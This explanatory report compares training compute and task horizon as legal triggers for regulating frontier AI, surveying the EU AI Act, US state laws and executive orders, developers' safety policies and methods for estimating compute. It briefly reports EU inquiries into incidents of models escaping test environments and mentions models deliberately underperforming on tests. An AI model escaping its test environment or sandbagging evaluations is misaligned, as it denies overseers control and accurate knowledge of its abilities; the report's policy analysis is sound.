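# Training compute and task horizon as triggers for regulating general-purpose AI

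## What a regulatory trigger is, and the two measures compared here

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can be put to many uses, from writing software to summarising medical papers. The most capable of these models raise concerns about severe harm, such as helping someone attack a network or build a biological weapon, and the European Union and several US states now place extra duties on the companies that build them. These duties are costly and most models do not warrant them, so the law needs a trigger, which is a measurable condition that brings a model or its developer under duties such as notification, testing or audit.

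The triggers in force today rely mostly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A possible alternative is task horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do it.

Numerical triggers are common in other fields of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and scrutinizes whatever exceeds it more closely. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and faces stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. Risk varies continuously, but the bank and its supervisor both need to know whether the stricter rules apply. AI developers also need to know which rules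 apply to them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, if the scope of a law is unclear, some companies will comply with rules that do not bind them, others will break rules without knowing it, and the courts will have to resolve the remaining questions.

### Trigger, duty and risk

A regulatory trigger decides who comes under a law. It is separate from the risk the law is meant to reduce and from the duty that follows, though much of the argument about thresholds conflates the three. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) divides the problem further, into five questions: what the risk is, which models could pose it, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the law begins to apply, and what the law requires above that value. The trigger is the metric and its value together.

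US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, separated the risk, the trigger and the duty. The risk was serious harm to national security or public health. The trigger was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that crossed this threshold had a duty to notify the government, report how it protected the model against theft, and share safety test results, but it could continue building the model.

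The separation matters because a trigger can be good enough for one duty and too crude for another. Heim and Koessler propose that the more closely a metric tracks risk, the more expensive and lasting the duties it triggers may be. They would use training compute as an initial filter, then test the model itself to decide what safeguards the developer must adopt. The objection that compute measures risk poorly is strong against a law that would ban every model above a compute threshold, but weaker against one that only requires a letter to the regulator.

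A trigger can also apply to either a model or its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. Legislators would still have to define which companies are covered. Bommasani and colleagues warn against customary measures of company size such as headcount, since a small firm can build a very influential model (their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) and a large industrial group may only be experimenting with AI. A law can avoid this problem by covering any developer that has trained at least one model above a given compute or task-horizon threshold, so both measures can be used under either approach.

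### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Legislators can seldom measure what they care about, so they write rules about something related that they can measure. The standard example is a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. The limit is meant to make driving safe, but it is over-inclusive because it also forbids a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty road in good weather. It is under-inclusive as well, since a driver doing 50 in thick fog endangers everyone nearby without breaking the rule. Legislators accept both errors because drivers can follow a number and the police can check it, whereas an instruction to "drive safely" is hard to follow or check.

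For AI models, over-inclusion means catching models that pose little risk, and under-inclusion means missing models that pose serious risk. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes over-inclusion as a tax on developers, who must pay for audits and reports on models that pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion harms the public. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both at once, a legislator needs a metric that tracks risk more closely, or a second metric to use alongside the first.

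### One number for the whole model

Training compute and task horizon are both meant to be domain-general, meaning that each gives one number for the whole model. A regulator could instead use separate tests for specific dangers, such as helping with pathogens, finding flaws in software, or evading human control. Each test needs its own tasks, experts and pass mark, and together the tests cover only the dangers their designers thought of. With a single number for general ability, a regulator may catch a model whose dangerous skills nobody has yet looked for. However, the number does not identify any particular danger, so the regulator still has to find out what a model that crosses the threshold can do.

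Domain-general triggers also fit specialised models poorly. Executive Order 14110 set a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more to their capabilities. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biology.

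### Training compute

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model, compares the model's predictions with the data, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process an enormous number of times. Every step takes additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these floating-point operations, or FLOP. This total does not measure speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in operations per second corresponds to how fast the car can go.

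One Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used for training in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) if it runs at full speed for a week. A developer would need about 53,000 A100s running at full speed for a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. In practice, the developer would need more, because chips rarely run at full speed.

A model uses compute in several phases. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a large and varied body of data, from which it acquires general knowledge. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it takes more compute when the model reasons at length before answering. The drafter of a law has to decide whether to count only pre-training compute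 or include later phases, and that decision can change which models the law covers.

More compute has tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers know more from observation than from theory. As developers increase compute, parameters and data together, a model's error on material it has not seen falls along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. Lower error usually goes with better performance on practical tasks, but that relationship is much less regular. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides gradual progress. This explanation offers regulators limited reassurance, because what matters to them is often whether an attack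 works or fails.

Compute is thus a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* limits the strong correlation between compute and capability to "a given type of AI model". This qualification is important because better algorithms and data improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning that they reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Developers can also use distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one to give it much of the stronger model's ability at a lower training cost. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that the period of progress driven by larger pre-training runs is ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue.

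### Task horizon

Task horizon, by contrast, is based on the work a model can or cannot do. Its present form comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled a suite of 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One task, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes a person about nine minutes. Another, which takes about eight hours, is to rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs on graphics chips, aiming to make it thirty times faster without losing any function.

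The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded how often each one succeeded. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds on these tasks, and OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models of early 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

A horizon of 110 minutes refers to the time a human would need, and the model may finish far sooner. The model also cannot be relied on for every task below that length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed four times out of five, were four to six times shorter. Human time is also an inconsistent guide to what models find hard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that it puts very different kinds of task on a common scale,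 but that AI models fail at some simple spatial reasoning problems and have little trouble with other jobs that would take a person a very long time.

The measured task horizon also depends on how testers set up the model. A language model on its own only produces text. To carry out a task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can do well with one scaffold and badly with another. Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance, and if they do too little of it, the measured horizon will be too short.

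One way to strengthen elicitation is to let outside teams compete. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking contest in March 2025 in which two teams entered four AI agents, each a model with its scaffold, against more than 8,000 human teams. The best agent finished in the top tenth. The researchers used the results and the times of strong human teams to calculate a horizon for offensive cyber tasks alone. Such a horizon may differ from METR's, which is based largely on software and machine-learning tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that the horizon can vary by a large factor depending on the field and on the humans who set the times. Task horizon is therefore only as general as its task suite, whereas a count of training operations does not depend on the kind of data.

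### An input and an output

The basic difference between the measures is that compute is an input to training and task horizon is an output. A developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance from the planned model size and amount of data, and has good commercial reasons to do so because large runs are expensive. Task horizon can be measured only once the model exists. Extrapolating from past models gives an expectation for the field, not a measurement of a particular model.

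This difference limits the duties that each measure can trigger. If a law requires strong protection against theft while a model is in training, the developer must know before the run starts that the law applies. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to require good training data practices from a company that learns only after deployment that it has crossed the threshold. A trigger based on output can still govern the release of a finished model if the model is tested before release.

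However, an input does not measure the ability of the resulting model. Two companies can use the same amount of compute and produce models of very different ability because one has better data or methods. An operation count will not show that difference, but a test of the finished models might.

### Five tests for a trigger

Five properties decide how well a trigger works in law. They overlap with the criteria of Heim and Koessler and of Bommasani and colleagues.

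Ease of measurement covers how hard the number is to obtain, how likely two competent people are to get the same one, and who does the measuring. Bommasani and colleagues recall that an earlier AI rule in New York let companies judge for themselves whether it applied to them, and that hardly any complied as a result. A number that outsiders can check is more useful to a regulator than one that only the developer can produce.

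Timing concerns whether the number is available early enough for the duty it triggers, which may be protection during training, testing before release or reporting afterwards.

Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for a developer to stay below the threshold while keeping the capability. For example, after the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia altered its A100 and H100 to comply and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800. The department extended the rule to those versions a year later. A model developer might similarly look for a way of counting operations that gives a lower total, or let a model do worse on a test than it could.

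A measure is stable if a given value keeps its meaning as methods improve. Older US export controls on supercomputers show how quickly a threshold can become outdated. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It had to raise the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, and by the end of 2000 it had reached 85,000 million. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the metric itself no longer worked, but the government did not replace it until 2006.

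The last property is fit with dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to severe harm. A trigger may be cheap, early, hard to game and stable but still select the wrong models. Heim and Koessler stress that even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can withstand their attempts. Researchers can examine the narrower question of whether models with high training compute or long task horizons also do well when testers probe directly for skills such as carrying out a cyberattack.

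## Which rules use compute, and where task horizon already appears

The European Union and three US states now have compute thresholds in law. Under the EU's AI Act, a model falls into the strictest class because of what it can do, and the law treats a large amount of training compute as evidence of that ability. In the US state laws, the amount of compute is part of the definition of a covered model. This difference determines whether a developer can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and whether an official can add a model below it.

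### The AI Act: a capability test with a compute presumption

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant impact on the EU market because of either a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...".

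This definition is relative, so a developer cannot check a model against a fixed score, and a model that matched the leaders in 2024 may be far behind by 2026 without having changed. Article 51(1)(a) places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should establish with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The article names no benchmark, but under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

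The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that the Act "initially" sets the threshold at 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, describe compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act entered into force. They also count compute used after pre-training, such as for fine-tuning, towards the total. This reasoning does not depend on any finding that danger begins at 10²⁵.

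Under Article 52, a company that develops a model and puts it on the market (a "provider" in the Act) must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP knows before the run begins that the model will meet the condition, so the Commission can learn of the model months before anyone can test it.

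Read literally, Article 52 also requires notification from a provider that used less compute but whose model matches the leaders, because it refers to the capability condition as a whole. Such a provider would have to judge whether its model was among the most advanced without an official benchmark. In practice, therefore, most providers that notify are likely to do so because they reached the compute figure.

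The provider may contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class. Maldonado describes the rebuttal as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This fits Article 3, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a disappointing model would therefore have an argument.

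The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the training compute, the results of capability tests, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but it must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the class.

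Providers can rebut the presumption for models the threshold wrongly includes, and the Commission can designate models it misses, so the EU can tolerate a cruder threshold than a law without these procedures could. However, both procedures take time and expertise, and the Commission can designate only models it notices.

The Commission can also change the threshold. Under Article 51(3), it must adopt delegated acts, when necessary, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under a power the legislators have given it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can object, but they don't need to pass a new law. The text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, keeps the original threshold of 10²⁵.

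### What the EU can enforce since August 2026

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of its training data. If the model is classified as having systemic risk, *Article 55* also requires the provider to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) also lists a duty to protect the model against theft and misuse.

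These duties cost far more than a notification and last as long as the model is on the market. The Act partly follows the order that Heim and Koessler propose, using compute as a first filter and then testing. Providers must evaluate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the results should determine how much mitigation the model needs. However, the duties on security and incident reporting apply from classification onwards, whatever the tests show.

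Providers have had to meet these obligations since 2 August 2025, although the European Commission gives them until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market before that date. The Commission could not enforce the obligations for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information, demand access to a model for its own evaluation, and require a provider to reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, or make it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that evaluation can take place before release.

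The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

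The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. This second set concerns duties that do not depend on the compute threshold.

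On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the Commission believed that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She described requests for information as the usual first step and said formal investigations were possible.

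The trigger also depends on what companies disclose. The developer knows how much compute it has used, while the Commission normally learns the amount from the notification. Under Article 52, the Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

### How 10²⁶ spread through American law

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times higher than the EU's and comes from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Maldonado notes that no model on the market had crossed it at the time. The order's drafters thus aimed at the next generation of models, while the EU aimed at the leading models of the day. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls under the EU's presumption but outside every American definition that uses 10²⁶.

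President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. This ended the federal reporting duty the month before the release of Grok 3, which Maldonado identifies as the first model to pass the order's 10²⁶ threshold.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025 after the order had ended, kept its threshold and unit. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Computers can do some AI arithmetic with whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers, so including both prevents a developer from avoiding California's definition by switching number formats. The AI Act's definition covers only operations that involve floating-point numbers.

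New York's legislature first wrote a more elaborate test into its RAISE Act. The test combined the compute threshold with a minimum of $100 million in compute costs, and the law also covered models made by distillation. Maldonado reports that the amendments of March 2026 replaced both features with California's wording. Removing the cost minimum widens coverage, because a model above the 10²⁶ threshold stays covered even if cheaper chips bring the price of training it below $100 million. Removing the distillation clause narrows coverage, since a small model distilled from a covered one can remain below the threshold.

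Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold and also requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws in June 2026. Maldonado later counted Illinois among three states with such statutes.

The three laws share most of their structure. A developer that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents and, when it releases the model, publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or damage on the order of a billion dollars. Incident reports are due within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 72 hours in New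 York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation in California and at $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from the House of Representatives, would apply the same threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations at the federal level. The total expressly includes compute the developer later spends on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. The draft also covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so some duties could begin before the model exists. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

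The draft would also displace, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois most. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, a single federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would largely replace the three state ones, and states could not try another trigger for model development during those three years.

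Maldonado, writing for a think tank that is critical of the state laws, sees no strong technical basis for these definitions. She cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Her criticism of the number's origin is hard to dispute, since legislators took it from an order that had set it above the training compute of every model then on sale. Sharing one number spares companies from working out three different tests, but if 10²⁶ is badly placed, all of these laws will miss the same models.

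The American texts have no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal and designation, but they do provide for review of their definitions. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, and the federal draft would have the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, recommend updates each year from 2028. A recommendation does not change the threshold, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act.

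### The $500 million revenue test

The American laws combine compute with the size of the company. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers have to write a framework for catastrophic risk, which spares smaller companies the heaviest paperwork. The revenue test also means that the laws partly regulate developers, in the sense that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, although a company still comes under them by training a model above the compute threshold.

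Under Obernolte and Trahan's proposal, a developer would have to add the revenue of all its affiliates to its own, so a large corporation could not stay below the revenue threshold by placing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. The proposal also adds a lower threshold that the state laws lack. A company with $50 million or less in revenue would not be a frontier developer, however much compute it had used.

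A start-up could earn $40 million in 2026, raise several billion dollars from investors and train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2027. It would be a frontier developer with the lighter duties under the state laws, but the federal draft would impose no frontier-developer duties on it that year. Even if its revenue jumped to $900 million in 2027, it would become a large developer only in 2028, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

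Revenue is plausibly related to a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance, and perhaps to the number of people who use its models. It is only weakly related to what a model can do, since investors can pay for a training run long before customers do. In the United States, the revenue condition reduces over-inclusion but can only narrow the law, so a company with $10 billion in revenue and a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations stays outside it. In the EU, the number of users is a separate ground on which the Commission may bring a model in, which reduces under-inclusion.

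### A federal order based on cyber capability

At the federal level, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), creates a category of "covered frontier model" without a compute threshold. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model enters the category. The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision, in consultation with other officials.

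Participation is voluntary for developers, who can ask the government whether a model under development falls into the category. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and help to choose the partners who receive it early. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. It gave the agencies 60 days to set up the tests and the framework.

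This trigger is tied much more closely to a particular danger than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is. A small model could qualify if it were very good at breaking into networks, and size alone would not qualify a model without that skill. But the trigger covers only this one danger, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model.

The tests and the pass mark are both secret, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will reach the mark, though it could do so for a compute threshold. It needs a model that the government can test and an answer from the agencies. This uncertainty does limited harm in a voluntary scheme, where the worst outcome is a wasted application. Under a law with fines, companies would have good reason to object to a secret threshold.

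| Instrument | Threshold | Second condition | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute (a presumption) | None; provider may rebut, Commission may designate models below the line | Notify within two weeks; evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | Report training, security measures and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
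| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Amended March 2026; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in New York, with independent audits of large developers | Awaiting signature in June 2026; a statute in Maldonado's later count |
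| Great American AI Act (US) | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Revenue above $50 million; above $500 million for the strictest duties | Reports, risk framework, audits by licensed bodies | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Classified test of cyber capability; no compute figure | Developer chooses to take part | Government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Signed June 2026; voluntary |

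### Task horizon in developers' own policies

No instrument in the table explicitly uses task horizon to decide which models it covers. The tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, but they may include long tasks, since a serious network attack takes many steps. The closest precedents are in AI companies' own safety policies.

Anthropic came closest with the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in October 2024, which used task length as an early warning. The policy set a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software engineering tasks of two to eight hours. When a model reached it, Anthropic had to test the model more thoroughly and speed up its preparations for the next threshold, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Reaching the checkpoint did not automatically require stronger safeguards.

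The same policy contained a measure related to compute. Anthropic committed to a full assessment when a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had assessed, which it defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods). Six months' worth of improvements in post-training and elicitation would also trigger an assessment. The policy therefore combined an input measure with a task-length measure well before any legislature considered doing so. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, so the checkpoint is no longer in force, though it remains a precedent.

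As a model for legislation, the checkpoint leaves a good deal unspecified. It refers to "a wide range" of tasks but sets no success rate, and whether a model has reached it depends heavily on the rate a tester chooses. Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of just under two hours, but an 80% horizon of only about 18 to 28 minutes. In early 2025, the model had therefore almost reached the checkpoint at the 50% rate but was far from it at the 80% rate. A company can settle such a question internally, but a court would need the success rate and task suite in writing.

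OpenAI and Google DeepMind addressed the same concern, that AI models might take over AI research, but did not use task length. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One sign of the "Critical" level was a generation of progress taking a fifth as long as it had in 2024, sustained for several months. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

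These thresholds describe a job or a rate of progress. They may capture the danger better than a task horizon in hours does, since a model could complete many eight-hour tasks and still fail to run a research project. Outsiders would find them hard to check, because the baseline is the productivity of the company's own staff in 2024. If task horizon is measured on a fixed set of tasks, another laboratory can at least repeat the test.

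State laws also link company policies to compute thresholds. They use compute and revenue to determine which developers must write a framework for catastrophic risk, and each developer chooses the capability thresholds inside its framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a federal duty to "write, implement, comply with, and publicly post" such a framework. If the draft became law and a large developer included a task-horizon threshold in its framework, regulators could hold the company to it, even though Congress had not chosen that measure. The developer could revise the threshold if it published the change within 30 days.

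EU law provides a more direct way to consider task horizon. In its guidance on the Act, the European Commission states that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model with systemic risk under Annex XIII. Providers of models already classified as having systemic risk must also consider autonomous capabilities when they manage risk. A long task horizon would be natural evidence of autonomy, although the Act does not specifically require measuring it.

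The AI Office presented a survey of technological developments at a meeting of the Act's advisory forum on 16 November 2026, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Under Article 51(3), the Commission could add task horizon to the indicators of high-impact capabilities by delegated act, without new legislation. A state would have to amend its statute to add task horizon to the definition of a frontier model.

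## How to measure training compute for a legal threshold

A developer has to estimate a model's training compute, either from the size of the model and the amount of training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. Both estimates are simple multiplications. Deciding which operations to count is harder, because developers also use compute for synthetic data, models that teach other models, and unsuccessful experiments.

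The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate training compute under the AI Act. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) provided some of the expert input in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study and the guidelines use the same arithmetic but differ in some of what they count.

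### The parameter method

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The computer then works back through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many. This makes six operations per parameter per token, so the training compute C of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is:

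C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation for Llama gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% more than the simple formula. The difference is small because Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and very long texts for only about 5% of it. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

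N should also include only the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each token, because the computer performs no operations for the other parameters. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With all the parameters, it gives 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is also above the American threshold of 10²⁶. The formula in the Commission's guidelines uses the total number of parameters, but it is for dense models, which use all of them for every token.

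### The hardware method

The second method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips are idle much of the time while data arrives or other calculations finish.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and Meta used 16,384 of these chips for Llama 3.1 405B. The usual figure for the whole run is about 30.8 million chip-hours, which would occupy that cluster for 78 days. If utilisation was about 40%, the result is:

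(30.8 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The chip-hours are easy to establish from a company's records, but utilisation is less certain. At 30% utilisation the total would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50% it would be 5.5 × 10²⁵. To save memory, developers often have chips repeat calculations instead of storing the results. The guidelines leave out these repeated calculations, so the provider has to exclude them when measuring utilisation, which gives a lower figure than counting everything the chips did.

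The peak must be the one for the number format used in training. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8 bits but entered the 16-bit peak would report about half the true total. The guidelines give every operation the same weight, whatever its format.

Erben and colleagues recommend the same equal weighting, except for an experimental type of model with one-bit parameters. They suggest that the 6 in the parameter formula could fall to 0.16 for these models. A one-bit model with Llama's size and data would then total about 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the EU's threshold. But they derive 0.16 from energy savings, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. A law that counts operations should not adopt this adjustment without changing its unit.

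Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. But a chip's utilisation record doesn't separate the processes running on it, so if the law exempts a particular technique, the developer has to run that technique on separate chips or calculate its share with the parameter method. The hardware method also fails when part of the work runs on another company's machines, whose records the developer cannot see.

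### How far apart the estimates are

The two results for Llama differ by about 16%, and both place it between the EU and American thresholds. It would still be between them if the lower estimate were twice the true value, which would then be 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or if the higher estimate were half the true value, which would then be 8.8 × 10²⁵. Llama is also far above a lower EU threshold of 10²³ FLOP. European Commission guidance uses this threshold, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, to identify general-purpose models.

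Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published information to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They cite earlier work that put the maximum difference at about a factor of 2. Differences of this size are tolerable when comparing models a factor of ten apart, but not when a model is close to the threshold.

The European Commission lets a provider use any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. The provider must document its method and assumptions so that a regulator can see how it reached its estimate.

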